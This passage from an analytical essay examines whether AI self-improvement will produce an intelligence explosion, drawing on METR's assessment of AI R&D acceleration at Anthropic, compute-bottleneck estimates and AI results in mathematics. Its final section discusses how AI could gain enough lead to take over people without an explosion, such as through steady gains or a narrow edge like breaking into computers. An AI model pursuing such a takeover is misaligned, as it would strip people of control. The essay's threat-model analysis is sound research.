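The best reply is that a lossy loop can still accelerate. If half of all research effort were always wasted, θ would fall but λ and β would stay the same, so each doubling would take longer than it would without the waste but would still be shorter than the doubling before it. Friction stops the acceleration only if the wasted share grows with the number of agents, because that lowers λ. Lambert's second point, that the loss does grow this way, is therefore his strongest, but he doesn't measure how fast it grows, and whether the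 acceleration stops depends on that rate.

Lambert's first point looks weaker now than when he made it in early 2026. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, which took more than tuning one score. But Lambert could reasonably say that the harder test is still to come, because mathematicians can judge a proof by correctness alone, while a new language model has to be good at hundreds of things at once.

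### Whether ideas can replace experiments

Computing power for experiments is the most important bottleneck in AI research. A laboratory that gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips could think of far more experiments than it could run. The researchers might make up for this by choosing their experiments well and learning from small ones. If the results of small experiments don't hold at larger scale, the researchers will have to wait for more chips to run large ones.

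Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labor can replace computing power. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how much a company shifts from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is above 1, the company can replace one with the other fairly easily. If σ is below 1, it needs both, and a shortage of one limits the benefit of having more of the other. In terms of λ and β, their conditions for explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips are:

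| Substitution between labor and computing power | Condition |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
| In between (σ = 1) | λ × labor's share of research is greater than β |
| Hard (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |

In the middle row, where λ = 1.2 and β = 1, the loop accelerates if labor can easily replace chips. But if σ is 1 and labor accounts for half of research, λ in effect falls to 0.6, and each doubling takes 32 percent longer than the last. In the bottom row, an explosion is very unlikely because it would require discoveries to get easier, and Bloom and colleagues found that they get harder.

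To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. From this they estimated a σ of 2.58, which means computing and staff can easily substitute for each other.

They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. As the leading models grew, the cost of running an experiment at close to their scale rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they could not do without it. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a true value of zero would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

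Neither estimate is very reliable. The data cover 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing a company used for training. This holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, so the second estimate was bound to come out near zero unless staff numbers happened to offset this. The first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated computing prices another way.

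They also treat how much researchers can learn from small experiments as fixed. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the usual size, a laboratory can do a thousand times as many runs with the same compute. AI that kept getting better at drawing conclusions from small runs could weaken the bottleneck, even if σ were low.

Other evidence suggests that small runs have limits. Cunningham and colleagues discuss findings that improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. In the extreme case, a laboratory that stopped adding chips would eventually gain nothing more from better algorithms. But this history may be misleading, because companies knew they would soon have more chips and so looked for methods that worked well at large scale. A laboratory short of chips would look for different methods.

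In practice, the stock of chips does not stay fixed for long, because a company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips. This adds a slower feedback loop through the economy. Chollet's counter-reactions affect this loop too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Some of this uncertainty can be avoided by estimating how much more productive each improvement in AI makes research. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point requires software that is about 15 percent more efficient. When λ/β is 1, the loop can sustain its own acceleration only if that extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

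Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of improvement in Claude models sped up the work of Anthropic's engineers by about 9 percent. They spread the fourfold speed-up that the engineers reported over the 16 points the models gained after February 2025. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a speed-up of about ninefold. The true figure may be lower than 9 percent, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the speed-up per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

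### How short a round can get

All of these formulas treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back into research at once. But AI improves in rounds, because somebody has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote, a date by which ability would exceed every finite level.

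Growth reaches such a date only if it meets two conditions:

1. The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any limit.

Whether the AI's ability has a vertical asymptote depends on how fast the rounds of self-improvement shorten. If successive rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so no asymptote is possible, however much each round multiplies the AI's ability. If the rounds keep halving in length, as the accelerating laboratory's did, they all fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per round is enough to produce one.

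In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how self-improvement could accelerate. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If computers took over the research, the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Each later doubling would also take half as long as the one before, so the whole series would end within four years.

Nobody expects the time each round of self-improvement takes to shrink to zero. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades. The fast loops will probably run out of improvements soon unless the slow ones also produce improvements. Rounds therefore have a minimum length, which prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time.

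This supports part of what Chollet said, since it shows that bottlenecks in time are enough to rule out the most extreme scenario. But how much comfort it offers depends on where the minimum lies. Take the accelerating laboratory again, with rounds that start at 12 months and halve until they reach the minimum, and suppose that each round doubles the quality of its AI:

| Shortest possible round | Rounds completed in three years | Total improvement |
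|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 6 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 3 months | 8 | 256 times |
| 1 month | 17 | 131,072 times |

None of these laboratories reaches an asymptote, but almost anyone would call the last one's growth an explosion. The assumption that every round doubles quality is generous, because ideas get harder to find, and a smaller gain per round would lower all the totals. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a likely sequence in which growth accelerates while the rounds go from human to machine speed, continues for a while as a much faster exponential, and then levels off.

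By the same analysis, measurements like the 9 percent figure can neither establish nor rule out that growth is heading for an asymptote. They cover only a few years, and the answer depends on the whole future course of the loop. Even monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would not prove that an asymptote was coming. Growth without an asymptote could still be dangerous, since a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade's worth of progress every year.

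### How far an explosion has to go

Thorstad's argument works best against the most ambitious forecasts. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says such claims need exceptionally strong evidence, and he finds the evidence thin.

Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent machines. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is weak evidence that returns would hold up through many rounds of self-improvement.

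Besides harder ideas and bottlenecks, he cites physical limits, such as the smallest transistors being only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also points out that performance has grown far more slowly than hardware. Chips have 33 million times as many transistors as they did fifty years ago, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Several of these points are weaker as arguments against a software explosion. Limits on transistor size do not stop a laboratory from using its existing chips more efficiently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If AI could already do the research, software that was a thousand times more efficient would let a laboratory run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, so a software explosion does not require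 each AI to become a thousand times more intelligent.

Thorstad concedes that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". An explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, with years of progress in months, might not need to go further than that. Thorstad has a good case against godlike machines by a definite date, but even if he is right, a short burst of progress could leave AI well ahead of people.

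### Two percent growth

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave another reason to expect continuity when Patel interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He expected AGI to blend into the economy's long-running growth of roughly 2 percent a year, as computers and smartphones did. Those technologies changed daily life, he said, but caused no visible jump in GDP because each spread slowly and its effects averaged out. Like Chollet, he believes self-improvement has been going on for a long time, since programmers have always used software to write better software.

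Businesses' experience so far fits his view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three.

Patel objected that earlier inventions were tools for workers, while AGI would be labor itself. He argued that a country that suddenly gained billions of skilled workers, able to start companies as well as staff them, would not keep growing at 2 percent. Karpathy replied that this assumes a kind of sudden jump that has never happened. His reply has some merit, since even the Industrial Revolution took generations. But Kremer's long history shows that growth rates rose as the number of people who could have ideas increased, and developers could add AI workers as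 fast as they could find chips to run them.

Karpathy could also be right about GDP even if he is wrong about AI. Like Reed's isolated laboratory, the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe needs only "narrow" abilities, those that help improve algorithms. It could accelerate while hospitals, builders and schools changed slowly, and for a time national statistics would still show growth of about 2 percent.

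## What AI systems doing AI research have shown

AI systems now do enough AI research for outsiders to measure the effect. An intelligence explosion needs speed-ups that feed further speed-ups. Chollet's view also allows AI to speed up research, but it implies that bottlenecks will then absorb the gain, so that the pace levels off or falls back. Both stories begin the same way. Suppose a laboratory's normal pace of progress is 1 and AI doubles it:

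| Period | Pace if speed-ups feed further speed-ups | Pace if bottlenecks absorb them |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 1 | 1 |
| First year | 2 | 2 |
| Second year | 4 | 2 |
| Third year | 8 | 1.5 |

In the first year, an observer could not tell these laboratories apart by their pace alone. The observer would also need to know why the pace had doubled and whether the same cause could double it again.

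One version of Chollet's claim could fail in the first year, though. He gave two possible shapes for self-improvement, linear and sigmoidal. A confirmed doubling would count against linear progress, which never speeds up, but not against sigmoidal progress, which speeds up for some time before it flattens.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the nonprofit evaluator METR published on November 5, 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

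Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached this estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

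The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It may have fallen because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the pooled figure may be the misleading one. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, a problem METR's own test suite had run into earlier. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, so nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration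 was real or a statistical artifact.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased internal models make that interpretation hard to defend. They raised the estimate from roughly 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

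METR is less certain about the cause of the acceleration than about the pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that other factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

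*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This contradicts Chollet more directly than anything else in the assessment, but readers cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

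Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust the people involved. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic had a commercial interest too. It was about to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and a company in that position may benefit from appearing to make rapid progress.

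But in August Anthropic had played down the acceleration. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares two versions of the company's risk report from that month. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

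*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the two-part definition of dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought its findings showed that Anthropic had already passed this threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the announcement is partly a forecast, Chollet can dispute that part without disputing any measurement.

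### More code and more experiments

The laboratories' own reports contain more dramatic numbers, but most of these measure the amount of work done rather than the progress made. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's production codebase. According to Tom's Hardware, the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also said its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It did not claim that AI could yet design and build its own successor.

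Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build and reading the results, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise means either that the other work also got faster or that engineers now write a lot of code they would once have skipped. A commenter on Kwa's post had experienced the second case. AI let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

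OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, covers more of the research process. Before June, the company's coding agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had far more computing power than in 2025, which would have raised that number anyway.

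According to its own measurements, OpenAI has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, but people still do work that such a system would have to do itself. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

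OpenAI hopes to automate the whole research process, but it does not expect overall progress to keep up with these numbers. As agents take over the easier tasks, the hardest tasks to automate take up more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Chollet described this pattern in 2017.

The report also contains evidence that computing power is scarce. On August 7 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the reinforcement learning work analyzed in the report. Researchers quickly moved to other models, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so they evidently had many other experiments waiting for chips.

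### How a tenfold speed-up becomes a twofold one

Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about twelve times as productive. That looks hard to square with a doubling of progress, but Cotra argues that the figures agree. By her reasoning, progress can double only if researchers become about ten times as fast:

1. A model's ability depends on its software and on the computing power used to train it. Training compute did not grow any faster than before, so software has to supply the whole acceleration, which means improving about two to three times as fast.
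2. Better software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers' labor has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra puts the total at very roughly ten times.

She pictures each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than becoming a team of ten, whose members would get in each other's way. She argues that if this advantage grows with each new model, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

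Her calculation is also a good description of a bottleneck at work. A tenfold gain in one input became a twofold gain overall, and the same steps make each further doubling more expensive. If software and training compute normally supply half of the progress each, the first two steps give these figures:

| Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Researchers' speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
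| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

To double the pace again, AI would have to make researchers about fifty times as fast as they were without it, even if ideas did not get harder to find. That may be possible. Anthropic's engineers had earlier reported a fourfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop is that the speed-up grows by at least 15 percent for each point models gain on the Epoch index. A rise from fourfold to twelvefold would meet that condition if the models had gained about eight points or fewer in between.

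But both numbers are staff members' impressions. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

The second step of Cotra's calculation assumes that experiments received no more computing power than the old trend would have given them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks they probably received more. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has good reason to give them more chips. One Anthropic researcher METR interviewed was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code.

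Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

> software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the researchers' output and the company doubles its research compute. The added labor speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.46 and the added compute by a factor of 1.37, which together double its pace. If research compute had stayed on its earlier trend, AI would have needed to make the researchers 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. So the doubling that METR observed could have come from much weaker AI assistance than Cotra supposes. Tadepalli splits METR's 80 percent accordingly, crediting AI with 44 percent of the acceleration and research compute with 36 percent.

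This split assumes that Anthropic could get more chips at a steady price. If each extra batch cost much more than the last, the company would have added fewer of them, and AI would account for a larger share. METR may also have attributed the effect of the extra chips to AI, since they were useful only because AI had produced more ideas to test. That is a reasonable way to explain the past year, but a poor guide to an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because a laboratory would then get the extra ideas without the extra chips.

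Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. Tom Davidson thinks it clearly shows that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. Whether progress would then keep accelerating is another matter, and he changed his mind about that only moderately. He breaks the loop into three links:

- Better models supply more research labor. This link now looks much stronger to him than before.
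- More labor produces more research, even if computing power grows no faster. He finds this somewhat more likely than before, but thinks that a shortage of computing power could still slow things down later.
- More research produces better models. He revised this only a little, because some recent progress came from reinforcement learning making gains easier to find, and not from extra effort.

Davidson argues that a doubling driven by labor rules out the strictest bottleneck views, on which extra labor achieves almost nothing unless computing power speeds up too. That follows only if research compute did not speed up, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic doubled both labor and compute, even someone who thought labor could never replace experiments would have predicted the result. Davidson concludes that whether an explosion happens "could go either way", but he expects full automation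 to make progress two or three times as fast even without one.

### Naam's case that no explosion is visible

The futurist Naam wrote before METR's assessment came out, in a guest essay that Noah Smith published on September 27. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He saw no sign of acceleration in the data he had. He thinks laboratories need exponentially more resources to keep up their present pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

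In a simple version of his point, a loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another of the same size. A weaker loop is still useful, but its gains soon shrink to almost nothing. If each improvement leads to another a fifth as large, an initial improvement of 100 units leads to a further 20, then 4, then less than 1, and the total never passes 125. If each is a tenth as large, the total stays below about 111.

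METR's figures allow a rough check on Naam's estimate. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI supplies 0.8 of the present 2, or 40 percent of all progress. In a self-sustaining loop, AI would supply all of it, so the present loop would have to be two and a half times as strong. With Tadepalli's 44 percent in place of METR's 80, AI supplies only 22 percent, and the loop would have to be about four and a half times as strong, which is close to the lower end of Naam's range. The check assumes that the pace has settled at its new level, which is doubtful after a single year. It shows that Naam's estimate does not differ drastically from what METR's findings imply, and that the answer depends heavily on how much of the credit for extra computing power goes to AI.

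Cunningham and colleagues are less pessimistic about the loop. They estimate 9 percent per point, while 15 percent is needed, so the shortfall is less than a factor of two. The estimates disagree too much to settle whether the loop is weak.

Naam's claim that nothing had accelerated now looks weakest, because METR had internal data that he could not have seen. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected a limited effect, with AI speeding up progress this year by only 15 to 30 percent. Naam had warned that forecasters keep underestimating AI, that he might do the same, and that the field needed better data.

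Another reply is that the loop can grow stronger, because the ceiling in Amdahl's law rises as people do a smaller share of the research. An early measurement would then show a weak loop even if the loop later became strong. This reply requires AI to take over the tasks that people still do, and OpenAI's figures on planning and human intervention suggest that those are the difficult ones. Naam's estimate is best read as describing the loop in 2026, and it may not hold in 2028.

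### The Epoch index in late 2026

Public benchmark scores also show an acceleration, though its cause is less clear. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted straight lines and several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each fit predicted held-back data. Three of the four, including the index, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models seemed to be responsible. This is weak evidence for an explosion, because a new method can raise the rate of progress once without making the next method easier to find.

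Epoch AI estimated that the record score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its November 11 newsletter, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released about ten weeks earlier. At the old rate, the record would have risen by less than three points in that time. On November 17, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable.

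Five points in ten weeks is nearly twice the old rate, but this does little to confirm METR's estimate. Records come in jumps, so the gap between two releases is weak evidence of a trend. For example, measuring from Fable's release to the tie with OpenAI would have shown no progress.

It is also hard to say what "linear" means on this index. A steady 14 points a year is a straight line on Epoch AI's chart, and Chollet could fairly call it linear. But Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point requires software about 15 percent more efficient, so gaining 14 points a year requires efficiency to grow about sevenfold each year. The evidence for a recent acceleration suggests that the line has become steeper, which is harder for Chollet to reconcile with his view.

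### Mathematics as a test of the environment claim

Mathematics can be used to test Chollet's claim about environment, because a proof checker gives an AI immediate feedback without the AI having to try its work in the outside world. If slow feedback from the world is what limits minds, AI should be able to advance much faster in mathematics than in other fields.

"Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, looked at the hundred open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had taken 88 hours to find their solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds.

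These results fit the environment claim well, but they count against another part of Chollet's 2017 essay, which played down brainpower as a limit on what civilization can achieve. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for decades, with the same libraries as AI and no more need for experiments. They lacked enough thinking of the right kind, and AI supplied it. The same analysis found no support for the idea that AI had merely searched by brute force for counterexamples, which are often easy to verify once found. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

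The evidence gives more support to the claim about culture. The systems had learned from everything that mathematicians had published, and possibly from unpublished work too. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, says that OpenAI adopted its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. Either way, the systems started with a rich mathematical culture and went beyond it within months, so learning from human culture did not keep them near the human level.

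None of this is recursive self-improvement. A proof about fluid flow makes the next model better at proofs only if developers use it for training. Progress on the list must also slow down soon, regardless of the AI's ability, because at 32 problems every six months the hundred would run out in little more than a year.

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily results can be checked. Researchers don't have to wait years to see whether patients recover, but testing an idea about training takes chips and time, and a good score doesn't prove that the model is useful. In mathematics, 32 famous problems were solved in six months, sixteen times the best earlier rate, while the pace of progress at Anthropic only doubled. Comparing the sizes of these increases means little, because one is measured in famous problems and the other in index points. But similar generations of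 models produced a far more visible surge in mathematics, where results are very easy to check, as one would expect from Chollet's account of the environment.

### Findings that separate the two views

The extra code, the agents' many hours of work and the mathematics fit both views, because AI could do a lot of work very quickly under either. Anthropic's doubling also fits both if Chollet means that progress follows a sigmoid. If he means that progress in AI itself is linear, METR's central estimate is evidence against his claim, but the low end of its range is hardly evidence against it.

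The relation between effort and progress is more informative. If Cotra is right that doubling the pace of progress took a tenfold speed-up in research labor, bottlenecks are already absorbing most of the gain, as Chollet said they would. The evidence for an explosion is that researchers' reported speed-up seems to be growing quickly from one model to the next, and that METR expected no bottleneck to stop further acceleration within a year. An explosion requires labor gains to grow faster than bottlenecks can absorb them, and we can't tell whether they do from a single year's average pace.

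A second year of data would be a much better test. If Anthropic's models keep improving but its pace in the year to October 2027 stays near twice the old rate, Chollet will have been right about at least this stage. If the pace reaches three or four times the old rate while computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, that would be strong evidence for the feedback Good described. Anthropic could allow part of this test sooner by publishing how much computing power its experiments have used since 2024.

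## The step from no explosion to no takeover

Suppose the next year of data favors Chollet. Anthropic's pace stays at about twice the old rate, and human-level AI arrives around 2030 without setting off an explosion. Many people would conclude that they no longer had to worry about AI takeover. Written out in full, their reasoning would be:

1. To take over, AI would have to be far more capable than everyone who opposed it.
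2. Only an intelligence explosion could put AI that far ahead.
3. There will be no intelligence explosion.
4. So AI takeover is not a serious risk.

The first three statements together imply the fourth. Chollet devotes almost all of his 2017 essay to defending the third. He doesn't state the first two, although the fourth depends on them just as much.

He mentioned fears of extinction and takeover, but only when describing what others believe. He referred to "the accidental end of the human race" at the start, and in a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that people with extremely high IQs "would take over the world" if brainpower were decisive, as some people fear AI will. His closing claim was only about pace. Readers who concluded that takeover was impossible made that inference themselves, though the opening invites it.

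Even someone who finds each of the three premises likely should be careful with the conclusion, because the argument needs all three to be true. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. That leaves a 27 percent chance that at least one premise is false and the argument fails. The risk of takeover may be lower than 27 percent, since takeover might not happen for other reasons.

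### Getting far ahead without an explosion

AI could become far more capable than people even if it improves at a steady rate. On an imaginary scale where the best people score 100, an AI that reaches 100 in 2030 and gains 10 points a year would score 200 by 2040. An explosion might have produced the same score by the end of 2030.

Slow progress still helps, because people get ten years to notice and fix problems and have better AI systems to help them. In 2040, anyone opposing a hostile system that scores 200 can use the previous year's systems, which score 190. In the fast case, they might have nothing better than systems that score 100. But the older systems are useful only if they are really on people's side, and if developers trained both generations by the same methods, both may have the same faults.

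Chollet's later claim that intelligence has a ceiling not far above the human level would support the argument better than linear progress does. If AI leveled off just above the human level, the gap between AI and humans would stay small however much time passed. But the ceiling he describes is on how efficiently a mind can learn. It would not stop developers from running a million such minds or running them very fast.

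AI could also get ahead without improving itself, which is why Yudkowsky pointed to how suddenly Go programs improved. Researchers might find a method that works just as well for a skill that matters more for gaining power, such as breaking into computers.

Chollet had argued that software is only one cog in a bigger process, which limits how useful it can be. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if an AI could work out which protein would fold into any shape it wanted. He argued that it could then build its own biology, and eventually molecular machinery, so it would hardly need the rest of the economy. Programs that design proteins have since become common, but they have given nobody that kind of independence. Scientists still have to make each protein in a laboratory and test whether it works, as Chollet's claim about the environment would suggest. The example does show that an AI might be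 able to overpower people without being better than them at everything, if it were far better at one thing they had no time to defend against.

### What Chollet has said about the danger

In his 2017 essay, Chollet also gives an argument against takeover that does not depend on the pace of progress. "Intelligence is not a superpower," he wrote, meaning that exceptional intelligence does not by itself bring exceptional power. If that is true, even an AI produced by an explosion might not gain exceptional power, just as most geniuses don't.

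The evidence from high IQs is weak. But if Chollet is right that power comes mainly from a person's position, tools and institutions, that removes one reason to fear superintelligence and also undermines the idea that takeover requires it. A system of ordinary intelligence could then become powerful because people put it in a powerful position. Dictators have rarely been the cleverest people in their countries. So Chollet cannot comfortably combine this argument with the premise that AI would have to be far more capable than its opponents to take over.

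On the Lex Fridman Podcast of September 14, 2019, Fridman asked Chollet why people find it so appealing to imagine AI destroying civilization. Chollet said it was a good story that resembled religious myths in which the world ends and a new order follows. This may explain why some people believe in an AI catastrophe, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

Fridman then asked about long-term existential threats. Chollet first talked about companies and governments using algorithms to control people, and asked if Fridman meant the story in which "robots just take over". Fridman answered that the threat he had in mind required a loss of control over algorithms but no singularity. This was very close to asking whether takeover depends on an explosion, and Chollet did not say that it does. He agreed that there were concerning trends, declined to make long-term predictions, and said that nobody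 could yet see what the dangers of AI would be in 50 or 100 years. He preferred to talk about present harms, such as the manipulation of people through AI-run media, and added that society was handing more and more decisions to algorithms with very little supervision.

In 2019 this was a reasonable answer from someone who did not think human-level AI was close. It is much less useful now that he expects human-level AI in about four years, because not knowing what AI will do in 2069 is no reason to think it will be safe in 2030.

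Later in the same podcast interview, Lex Fridman asked Chollet how hard it would be to give AI human values. Chollet called the problem "objective function engineering", which means choosing the quantity that a system learns to maximize. He predicted that doing this well would become a job title, and said that as developers automate everything else, people will concentrate on what drives the whole system. He treated this as an important engineering task and gave no sign that he thought it might fail badly.

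His other main reason is that intelligence is a tool. In *Francois Chollet*, a June 2024 interview with Patel, he compared it to a pathfinding algorithm in a strategy game, except that the map shows possible future situations instead of terrain. "Once you set a goal," he said, it finds a way to get there. According to the undated notes to his interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), he does not share other researchers' apocalyptic concerns, because intelligence only turns information into useful models and is not dangerous in itself, so the danger depends on how people use it. That interview probably took place before the o3 test, since he still credited language models with "near-zero intelligence".

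This fits an essay Chollet wrote in July 2016. He summarizes it on his website as saying that a technological revolution won't necessarily benefit humanity, and that people have to make sure this one does. He accepts that AI could do harm, but expects any harm to come from the people who use it.

In these statements, he doesn't explicitly argue that human-level AI will stay under human control or give a numerical estimate of the risk of takeover. The idea that intelligence is a tool comes closest to such an argument.

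### Pathfinders that act

Chollet is right that intelligence and goals are different things. A car's navigation system finds excellent routes without having a destination of its own. But developers now sell AI agents, which are given a goal and can both plan the steps toward it and carry them out. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TWiT in an interview that today's tools mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", while companies are trying to combine intelligence and generality with autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently.

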